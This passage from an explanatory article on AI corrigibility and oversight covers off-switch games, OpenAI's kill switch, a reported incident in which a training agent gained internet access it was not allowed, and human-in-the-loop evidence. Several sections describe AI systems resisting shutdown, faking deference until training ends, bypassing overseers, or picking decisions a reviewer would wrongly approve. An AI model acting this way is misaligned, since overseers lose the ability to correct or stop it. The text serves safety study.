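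This reply is weaker for an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs. Overseers who approved the agent have not examined every program it will write, so they need limits that apply to those programs too. They also need to define harm. The proof assumes that somebody has turned "harms people" into a condition a computer can test, but nobody has done this for most real decisions.

### Staying in control without winning

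Russell's comparison treats control as something that the better decision maker takes from the other. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines people as being in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and can reliably achieve them. On this view, power over other things is useful only as far as it helps people do this. The paper gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but still goes hungry because they can't cook.

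One account lists four requirements for being in control. People must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working control loop that senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. They also need requisite variety, which includes acting often enough, soon enough and forcefully enough. Finally, the parts of whatever they use to reach their goals must have sufficiently compatible aims.

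None of these requires people to make better decisions than an AI system. Suppose a city's AI traffic controller starts behaving in a way that nobody understands or can correct. The city has lost control of its traffic lights, but residents who can take the train still have control over getting to work. Chin and colleagues describe control as relative to who is supposed to have it and to the level of the goal, so people can lose it at a lower level while keeping it at a higher one.

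People can also lose control because of a system that isn't clever. If a booking program deletes a hospital's appointments, the hospital loses control over its day, though the program has no plan and gains nothing. Chin and colleagues argue that AI disruption can be enough to make people lose control even if no AI system gains it, and that this has long been possible. They also discuss 2025 work by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on how economies, cultures and states might gradually stop serving human preferences as AI spreads. An off switch would be little help against that gradual change, because there would be no single decision to stop.

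The definition is so broad that a drought can make a farmer lose control just as an AI system can. It therefore can't replace Russell's narrower question about a system that resists. But it does show that overseers can also protect themselves by keeping alternatives that don't depend on the system. This works only if the system can't interfere with those alternatives. If the same controller also ran the trains, the residents would again need a way to stop it.

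### When to use the switch

OpenAI has built an unusually fast off switch. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes how the company combines alignment, isolated computing environments, blocking safeguards and monitoring. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It therefore does not count on a model in training to behave well or defer to its overseers.

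The switch is part of a central system that tracks the jobs running on the company's research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the switch halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Model output also stops if the central system fails. The halt acts on the infrastructure that runs the models and works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

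An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how little of the total delay such a switch can remove. An agent in training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the job stopped two and a half hours after that. The whole episode lasted up to 2 hours and 48 minutes, and 35 seconds is about a third of one per cent of that. A faster switch would shorten any part of the two and a half hours that went on carrying out the stop, but not the time people spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do.

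After the job stopped, OpenAI had no trouble keeping its models stopped. It suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause. Premise 4 was false of these models, at least under those conditions. The agent had access that its overseers had tried to deny it, but they could still turn it off. Like Wiener's factory owner, they needed to know sooner that they should.

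Overseers can make up for some of their uncertainty by stopping before they are sure. Suppose a pause costs $100,000 and an unchecked breach would cost $10 million. If the pause would prevent the breach, it is worth the money on average whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1%. OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind in August. After a highest-priority alert, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The September job ran for much longer than 30 minutes after review began, perhaps because its alert did not have the highest priority.

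This rule makes checking easier, because the responders can stop a job without first proving that it is harmful. But they still need an alert, so anything the monitors miss can continue indefinitely. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watches, and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying.

A law that let officials order a shutdown would have the same limitation. A US bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would let the homeland security secretary order a company to shut down a model after certain incidents. It was still in committee in early September, according to The Next Web. Such an order can prevent another incident, but only if someone recognises the first one.

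Machines could decide to stop a system faster than people could. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's eventual aim is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, and by November the company was automatically stopping research jobs if it detected that a model had reached the internet. Automation suits this case because the test has a clear answer. A model that gives subtly wrong advice about which drug to develop triggers no such test, and a company may spend years on the drug before anyone sees a reason to shut the model down.

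## Whether accepting correction can be the system's best decision

Overseers who recognise a harmful decision but can't force the system to stop may still be able to stop it by asking. Premise 5 is that the system has no reason to comply. The bottle-counting factory controller had no reason to, because both shutdown and reprogramming would mean fewer bottles.

This reasoning depends on the controller being certain that bottles are what matters. Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have shown that if designers make a system uncertain about its goal, it can have its own reason to accept correction while searching for the best decision. That reason weakens as the system becomes more certain of its goal or trusts its overseers less.

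### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a human and a machine share one utility function, but only the human knows it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles behind the idea: the machine's only objective is to satisfy the human's preferences, it starts out uncertain about them, and it ultimately learns about them from what the human does.

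Such a machine can treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it has guessed wrong. Its owner also doesn't have to write down a complete and correct goal before starting it, which is the step Wiener warned about.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. Suppose a household robot is thinking of felling a tree that shades its owner's living room. It believes there is a 70% chance that the owner would welcome the light, which would make felling the tree worth +10. It believes there is a 30% chance that the owner loves the tree, which would make felling it worth −20. The owner knows which is true. The robot has three possible moves:

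- It can act at once, without giving the owner a chance to stop it. This is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average.
- It can propose the action and wait. The owner then either lets it go ahead or switches it off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is also worth 0.

The robot's incentive to defer, written Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the better of the other two moves:

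Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

*U* is what the action is worth to the human, E is the average over everything the robot thinks *U* might be, and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. A rational owner always allows the felling if it is worth +10 and always blocks it if it is worth −20. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and Δ is 7 − 1 = 6, the expected loss that the owner's veto prevents.

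Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A rational human intervenes only when this improves the outcome, so waiting avoids the bad outcomes of acting at once and allows the good ones that switching off would rule out. Even when the robot is 99% sure the owner wants the tree felled, waiting is worth slightly more than acting (9.9 versus 9.7).

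The robot defers here because it maximises expected utility, which is also why the bottle-counting controller resists. They behave differently because, in the robot's case, the owner's choice carries information about the robot's goal. The robot has no such reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, which is as likely to interrupt a good plan as a bad one.

Corollary 1 shows that when the robot is certain what the action is worth, waiting is optimal only if the human is perfectly rational. If the robot knows that felling the tree is worth 10, waiting for a perfectly rational owner's permission is also worth 10. But if there is any chance that the owner will wrongly refuse, acting at once is better.

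### Overseers who make mistakes

Real owners sometimes give the wrong answer. Suppose the owner of the tree does so with probability *e*, whether or not felling it is a good idea. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.3 × *e* × 20 = 7 − 13*e*

This is better than acting at once, which is worth 1, as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46%. The owner therefore keeps control of the robot even if they do only slightly better than a coin toss.

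The owner's position is much weaker if the robot becomes more confident, for instance by reading years of the owner's messages about the garden.

| Robot's confidence that felling is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Error rate at which the robot stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13*e* | About 46% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | About 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | About 2% |
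| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | 0% |

An owner who errs one time in five can stop the robot in the top row but not in the other rows, where the owner is just as reliable but the robot is too confident to defer.

If the robot's confidence is justified, this owner is better off being ignored. At 95%, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth only 7.4. But suppose the robot believes 95% when the evidence supports only 70%. It still acts at once, which is worth 1, when deferring would have been worth 4.4. Overseers want an off switch mainly for cases like this, in which the system is confident and wrong, but its overconfidence also stops it from deferring.

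A confident robot will still defer if it sees that a mistake could do great damage. If the 5% risk were that the tree would crush a neighbour's shed, a loss of 180, acting would be worth only 0.5, and the robot would defer even to a human who was wrong nearly 49% of the time. But this requires the robot to have considered that the tree might hit the shed.

Whether the robot should defer also depends on which kind of mistake the human makes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the human's reliability to differ between good and bad proposals. Suppose the robot is 70% confident that its proposal is good, and acting without permission is worth 1. If the human rejects 80% of good proposals but never allows a bad one, deferring is worth 1.4, so the robot still asks. If the human approves everything, deferring is worth 1, the same as acting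 without permission.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They set the probability that the human allows an action at

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 5, the owner wrongly blocks a +10 action about 12% of the time but wrongly allows a −20 action less than 2% of the time. Deferring to this owner is worth about 6.1 to the robot that is 70% sure, far more than the 1 it gets by acting. To the robot that is 95% sure, deferring is worth about 8.35, slightly less than the 8.5 it gets by acting, so the same owner loses control of it.

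Sometimes a designer wants the machine not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. An incentive to defer that depends on the human's reliability handles this case well, but it also gives a very capable system little reason to defer to an adult if the system rates the adult's judgment much as the car rates the toddler's.

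### Keeping the machine uncertain

Designers could try to preserve deference by making the robot less confident than its evidence justifies. If the owner errs one time in five, a robot that should be 95% sure but acts as if it were 70% sure will always ask, which lowers the payoff by 1.1 per decision. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from, so preserving deference this way may sacrifice more value as the work becomes more complex.

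The machine also needs some way to represent its uncertainty. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first sends the robot a list of choices, such as which of two risottos has the better amount of butter, and the robot uses the list to estimate the human's utility function. In 1,000 simulations with 30 somewhat unreliable choices each, robots that kept track of how wrong their estimate might be sometimes deferred to the human. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, because it treated that estimate as certain.

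Benavoli and colleagues say the robot that never deferred is like an ordinary neural network that gives no measure of its uncertainty. They also show that the tie in Corollary 1 disappears if answering the robot is any burden to the human. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences will then never defer, even to a perfectly rational human, because it would be imposing that burden to get an answer it already has.

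*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questions whether uncertainty about what people want is enough to make an AI system accept correction. In one example, a robot called Rob must decide whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer reflects what she wants. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that it doesn't, Rob does better by not asking. That is a small margin, given that Alice might lie, deceive herself or answer over a bad line.

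Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer. But deferring means letting her answer settle the matter, and Rob has no reason to do that. If 2% of her answers were misleading, Rob could listen and then book the hotel whatever she said. The theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average therefore supports listening to people more strongly than obeying them. The case for listening also depends on assumptions that may fail. Neth notes that a machine designed to give extra weight to worst cases may avoid information that might mislead it.

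Designers turned to uncertainty because they could not write down a correct utility function. But whether Rob defers depends on its *prior*, the probabilities it starts with, and Neth argues that a correct prior may be just as hard to write down. This is a serious objection to any claim that uncertainty guarantees deference, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that uncertainty makes deference common, which Neth accepts may be true. Neth replies that a single failure could be irreversible. For example, a confident machine might carry out a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

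### Obedience and usefulness

A machine that obeyed every order would avoid these problems, but it could never do better than the person giving the orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) model a robot that infers what a human values from a series of orders and acts on its estimate. They prove that the best possible robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. With any other human, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying, and as it learns, it ends up following only the orders that are best. It eventually gains more from disobeying when the human is less reliable, but it also learns more slowly, because bad orders are poor evidence of what someone wants.

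The theorem assumes that the robot's model of the human is right. Milli and colleagues simulated what happens when it is wrong. Robots were too obedient when their models included features that the human didn't care about, but they still eventually gained as much as possible. Those whose models left out something the human did care about were not obedient enough, and some did worse than if they had simply followed orders.

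For example, the delivery scheduler has no term for drivers' sleep, so if a manager orders a slower route to let a driver rest, it can't represent the manager's reason. It treats the order as a mistake and sends the driver on the fast route. The less a machine's model covers, the more often it will mistake sensible orders for errors.

A wrong estimate of the human's reliability did less damage, at least for one kind of robot. A robot that adopts whichever values make the human's orders most probable will choose the same actions however reliable it assumes the human is. The theoretically optimal robot's actions can change with that assumption, so Milli and colleagues suggest that designers might prefer the simpler robot.

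They also propose a way for a robot to notice that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one on its own. If it often can't, the robot keeps obeying. It therefore defers to people when it fails to understand them, which is what one would want from the scheduler. But this works only if the missing value affects the orders. If a manager has never had to mention sleep, the orders won't reveal that the scheduler has left it out.

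Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are much better, and should eventually decide for themselves when to obey. However, a robot with a poor model may be unable to tell that its model is not yet good enough for that.

### Machines that see what their overseers can't

In the original game, the human knows exactly what the action is worth, but an overseer who is much less capable than the AI usually does not. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave the human and the AI each private information in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that even a perfectly rational human can be better off with an AI that sometimes bypasses them.

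In their example, an AI assistant has code that deletes a user's files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 refuses, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 agrees, so the average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4. The assistant and the user have the same interests, so both prefer the second policy, even though it gives the user less control.

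If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, the user could decide correctly every time, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a human who receives everything the AI has observed can safely make all the decisions. But they also show that giving the human just some more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, sometimes makes the AI defer less under the best available plan. The first result also holds in reverse, so an AI that has observed everything the human has can safely make all the decisions. A much better-informed system therefore has reason to defer to its overseers mainly because they have private knowledge of their own preferences, which the system is trying to learn.

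Overseers must also decide when to pay attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a system that at each step either plays (goes ahead) or asks, while the human simultaneously chooses to trust it or oversee it. The human can correct the system only if it asks. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent cases where forcing a stop is infeasible or too burdensome, so their model assumes premise 4, and safety depends entirely on the system's deference.

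Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, whenever the system gains by acting more independently, the human does not lose. The main condition is that the two sides share a single score, and when either side changes its behaviour, its own payoff changes by exactly as much as the score. Another condition concerns the burden of asking. They present these conditions as specifications for designers to meet, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a system to meet them unless someone has built it to.

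In one of their tests, the researchers put lava in the path of a program that had already learned to cross a grid. The simulated human knew nothing about the task and picked at random among moves that avoided the lava. The program learned to ask the human when it was near the lava, and it reached its destination without touching any. So an overseer can be much less capable than the system and still be worth asking, provided it can recognise the danger. In a more realistic test, two language models played the system and the human on tasks such as granting access to a smart lock, and training them together reduced safety violations.

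Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, considers an overseer who can't recognise the danger. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the floor operator can't see. With the bracket in that state, the grab will probably topple the stack, and its expected value to the operator is −840. With a sound bracket it would be worth +430. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so from where she stands the grab is worth

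0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49

The operator would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. Asking would also lose 100 to delay, so the robot makes a grab it knows is dangerous without asking. It shares the operator's interests and has no goal of its own, but it fails her because it expects that asking wouldn't change her decision.

The failure disappears if the operator knows that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. She then learns about the bracket from the question and stops the grab. The robot puts the chance that she minds toppled stacks at 50%. Asking when there is a hazard is still worth 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320, or 96 when averaged over all shelves. A robot that asked about every shelf would lose this benefit, because she would no longer learn anything from its questions.

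Even without this understanding, the operator would intervene if she thought the chance of a hazard was above about 34%. She may come to think so after a few accidents, since a hazardous grab causes a visible accident nine times in ten. The robot can teach her with fewer accidents by asking anyway. If she does not react in time to stop the first grab, she will know what the next question means.

Unlike the robot in the original off-switch game, Tong's robot can't cancel the grab by itself, which makes the accident easier to produce. But a robot that could cancel would still have to guess how much the operator cared about speed. In both cases, the system's willingness to defer is useful only if the overseer understands what she can infer from being asked.

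### A machine that has learned all it can

The most discussed objection to assistance games is that the machine's uncertainty about what people want may run out. Once it has learned everything it can, it gains nothing more by deferring to them. A machine that foresees this may start resisting correction earlier, while it is still uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to Russell's centre at Berkeley.

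Suppose a factory controller assigns equal probability to the owner wanting bottles and the owner wanting jars. It can make 100 of either, while the owner, running the plant by hand, would make 60 of the right one. If the controller guesses, its expected output is 50 useful items, so it does better by letting the owner switch it off and take over. But it may also be able to prevent the owner from switching it off for a week, watch what the owner does, and then make 100 of the right product. Since 100 is more than 60, it resists being switched off, even though it is still uncertain about what the owner wants.

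Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its objective. They write that if there were other sources, the robot might have an incentive to disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

Defenders of assistance games reply that this controller does the owner little harm. If the owner does want either bottles or jars, the owner gets 100 of them instead of 60. They argue that a machine has a reason to keep people involved while it is still learning what they want, and no need to defer once it has learned this correctly. On this view, the objection is really about choosing a prior that lets the machine eventually learn the correct preferences.

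Critics answer that corrigibility was supposed to protect people who had given the AI the wrong prior. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't quite sure what that colour is. The AI would have a reason to ask people about the colour but no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips, because it is uncertain only about the colour. More evidence can't correct this, because the hypothesis that people don't want paperclips isn't among those the AI considers.

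Designers could give the machine a broader range of hypotheses, and the simulations by Milli and colleagues suggest that including too many hypotheses is safer than including too few. They could also point out that people's preferences keep changing, so there is always more to learn. Both replies extend the period in which the machine defers, but neither makes it permanent. If some uncertainty remains that no observation could reduce, the machine will act on the average of the remaining possibilities, as it would with a fixed goal.

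The objection therefore refutes the idea that uncertainty alone can keep a system corrigible no matter how capable it becomes. Neth's argument reaches nearly the same conclusion without assuming that the machine ever finishes learning, because slightly unreliable answers are enough. But uncertainty can make a system defer early on, when it knows least about people, as long as asking them is the best way to learn more.

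### Deference that doesn't depend on confidence

Other researchers have looked for designs in which the system accepts correction however sure it is. Wängberg and colleagues list several such designs. One keeps the system from learning that anyone can shut it down, which would be hard to combine with the broad knowledge that makes a system useful. Another makes the system prefer shutdown. Few people would buy such a system, although it would do little damage because it would switch itself off as soon as it was able to cause any.

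A third design is *indifference*. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem of modifying an agent's utility function so that the agent would allow shutdown but otherwise behave as before. An entry on *utility indifference* points out that adding a shutdown routine isn't enough, because the system would still have its usual reason to keep anyone from triggering it.

Soares and colleagues' approach compensates the system for what it loses. If the bottle factory controller expects to make 100,000 more bottles, its designers credit it with 100,000 bottles when the manager switches it off. The controller then gains nothing by resisting, even if it is certain that the manager is wrong. But the credit has to be exact. If it were 90,000, the controller would still prefer to keep running, and if it were 110,000, the controller would have a reason to provoke the manager into pressing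 the switch. An indifferent controller also has no reason to look after the switch, so it would not give up even one bottle to stop a forklift from cutting the switch's cable.

Thornley, who used preferential gaps to argue against coherence theorems, proposes building such gaps into the system. The controller would prefer more bottles to fewer when the stopping time is the same, but would have no preference between futures with different stopping times. For example, it would rather stop at noon with 500 bottles than with 400, but would have no preference between stopping at noon with 500 and stopping at six o'clock with 1,000. Adding one bottle to either option would not create a preference, so exact credits are unnecessary.

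Thornley also requires the system to reject any option that leaves it worse off at every possible stopping time. Suppose the controller could make ten bottles in the time it would take to disable the switch. Disabling the switch would leave it with ten fewer bottles whenever it stopped, so it leaves the switch alone. The drawback is that it also won't give up ten bottles to prevent an accidental shutdown. A more basic difficulty is that developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their preferences directly. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in small simulated worlds to choose in roughly this way, but it remains unclear whether the method would work on a general-purpose system.

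Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a design that ranks the system's objectives in this order: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects and doing the task. The weights are so far apart that no success at the task can make up for failing a higher-ranked objective. If the task is worth at most 1 and deference is worth 100, a system that is 99.9% sure its owner is mistaken still gains at most 1 by disobeying and loses 100. Nayebi proves that a small set of such objectives guarantees corrigibility in a version of Garber and colleagues' game, and extends the analysis to several steps.

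This removes the link between confidence and deference, along with its benefits. If the toddler had the switch, Nayebi's system would stop the car when the toddler told it to. In the file-deletion game, an assistant that always waits gets its user an average payoff of 1 instead of 7/4. Designers also have to define each objective in terms that software can measure. Nayebi counts an off switch as working if the system ends up off when it waits and the human tells it to stop. That test is clear, but it is much harder to write one for telling the truth or avoiding side effects.

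*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead has the machine preserve people's power to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without trying to learn which goals they actually have. Heitzig and Potham measure power in bits. If disabling the off switch cut the number of outcomes that a person could bring about for certain from eight to four, the person would lose 1 bit of power, so the machine would have a reason not to disable it. They argue that corrigibility should follow from this objective without a separate rule. A machine that doesn't form beliefs about people's actual goals can't become overconfident about them. But it still relies on a model of how people behave when they have a given goal, and it may protect options that nobody wants by giving up something people do want.

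All these proposals describe preferences that a corrigible system should have, but developers would still need to produce them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts Paul Christiano's suggestion that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility a *stable attractor*. A system that was already roughly corrigible would then tend to become more so, for example by helping its developers find and fix the ways in which it wasn't. Developers would find it hard to tell when training had got that far, because a system with some other stable goal would also have a good reason to defer until training was over if it understood that they would retrain it for resisting.

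## Putting a human in the loop

Even a system that accepts every correction needs someone to correct it. Companies and legislators usually propose a *human in the loop*, a person who must approve, or can veto, the system's decisions. But a veto only stops harmful decisions if the person can tell which ones are harmful, and according to premise 3, they can't.

### Approving, monitoring and directing

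"Human oversight" can mean three different jobs. Suppose a benefits office uses an AI system to decide 2,000 claims a day.

- *Approving*: a caseworker reads each decision and signs it before it takes effect.
- *Monitoring*: decisions take effect at once, while a supervisor watches and steps in if something looks wrong. Engineers often call this being "on the loop".
- *Directing*: a manager sets the system's aims and rules, then reviews the results every month.

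Approval can stop a mistake before it hurts anyone, but at five minutes a claim it would keep 21 caseworkers busy all day. Monitoring takes fewer people, but they may act too late. A manager reading monthly figures can't help someone whose claim the system wrongly refused on the first of the month. However, the manager may be the only person to notice that the system refuses twice as many claims from one town as from its neighbours, because no single claim would reveal the pattern.

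### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight is mainly there to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have four things:

- *Causal power*: they can change what the system does, or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives them none.
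- *Epistemic access*: they know enough to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- *Self-control*: they can decide to take that action and carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: they want to reduce the risk.

Overseers lack causal power according to premise 4 and epistemic access according to premise 3. They can also lack self-control or the right intentions, however simple the system is. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may be so dull that no normal person could stay focused. A racist overseeing university admissions could use the override to turn down applicants of colour whom the system had ranked highly.

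Ordinary workplace rules can also undermine an overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also make sure the hiring system treats everyone fairly, two duties that may conflict. Requiring overseers to justify their decisions can encourage them to pay attention, but if they have to file a report after every override, they may let a bad decision stand.

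### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has made human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14 of its AI Act, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the amended text, lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

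1. understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
2. stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This extra rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

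Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national arrangements were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

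Article 14 covers causal power and epistemic access, but it does not mention the overseer's intentions or set a minimum share of errors the overseer must catch. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who the human in the loop is, and that existing systems penalise people who override the AI.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Green concludes that, according to the vast majority of research, people can't reliably do what these policies require. The policies may even do harm, because having a human in the loop can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and let an agency adopt it without fixing it. Green wrote before most of the research on generative AI, but there is reason to expect the problem to get worse as systems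 improve.

### When an override helps

Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a human reviewer does so 75% of the time. Their errors are independent, so the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong when the machine is wrong. Over 1,000 decisions:

- The machine is wrong 100 times, and the reviewer is right in 75 of those cases.
- The machine is right 900 times, and the reviewer is wrong in 225 of those cases.

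They disagree in 300 cases, or 30%, and the reviewer is right in only a quarter of them. If the reviewer overrides a share *h* of the 75 cases where they are right and a share *f* of the 225 where they are wrong, the final accuracy is

0.90 + 0.075*h* − 0.225*f*

| How the reviewer treats disagreements | Overrides when right (*h*) | Overrides when wrong (*f*) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0% | 0% | 90% |
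| Always overrides | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 82.5% |
| Has some idea when to override | 60% | 30% | 87.75% |
| Has a good idea when to override | 80% | 20% | 91.5% |
| Selects perfectly | 100% | 0% | 97.5% |

A reviewer who always overrides the machine has replaced it. One who always chose correctly between their own answer and the machine's would fail only in the 25 cases where both are wrong. Between these extremes, review improves accuracy only if *h* is more than three times *f*. A reviewer who is twice as likely to override when right as when wrong therefore makes the results worse, despite having real insight into their own judgement.

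The required ratio rises quickly as the machine improves. If the machine is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer would have to be more than six times as likely to override it when the reviewer is right as when the reviewer is wrong. At 99%, the ratio is 33, and even choosing perfectly when to override would raise accuracy by only three quarters of a percentage point.

These figures probably overstate how much the reviewer helps, because they assume independent errors. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that human and machine judgements may be correlated, since both can rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions. If the reviewer were right in only 30 of the machine's 100 mistakes, even perfect selection would reach only 93%. A system with a reason to get a harmful decision approved could make the correlation complete by choosing only decisions that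 the reviewer would also get wrong.

### Experiments with people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much scores vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 marks, people with AI would score about 6 marks above people alone and about 2 below the better of the two.

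When people were better than the AI at the task, people and AI together did better than either alone, beating people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so most of these comparisons tested letting people override the AI.

One of the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues included used the same set-up for different tasks. People classifying images of birds were right 81% of the time, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 55% and the combination only 69%. If errors were independent, always choosing the right answer when either the person or the AI had it would have given about 95% for the birds and 88% for the reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better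 at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, overseers under premise 1 are like the people judging hotel reviews, because the AI is better at the task than they are.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found the same pattern as the 2024 analysis in 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. There had been some reason to hope that this problem was fading, because *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

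AI agents did nearly all the work of finding these papers and extracting their results, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The estimated loss is also based on 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments test the AI alone. Even so, two largely separate sets of studies have now produced consistent results. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

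People can still wrongly overrule a system after being told how accurate it is. In a deception-detection experiment described in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants saw the predictions of a model that was right about 90% of the time, along with information about its accuracy and confidence. They were right only 76% of the time, so they would have done better to accept every prediction.

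In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where people could help an AI model. Their 1,586 questions covered factual knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 68.9% of the test questions right, while the majority answer from a group of people was right on 49.9%. The people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 15.5%, so the people and the model often missed the same questions, probably in part because some questions were hard for both.

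Perfect selection would therefore have reached 77.8%. The researchers' rule, which relied on how confident the model and the people were, reached only 69.3%. The model's confidence was a poor guide because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the questions where it was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. But people improved mainly by adopting the model's correct suggestions, and they did not improve significantly where it was wrong.

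### Breast screening in Sweden

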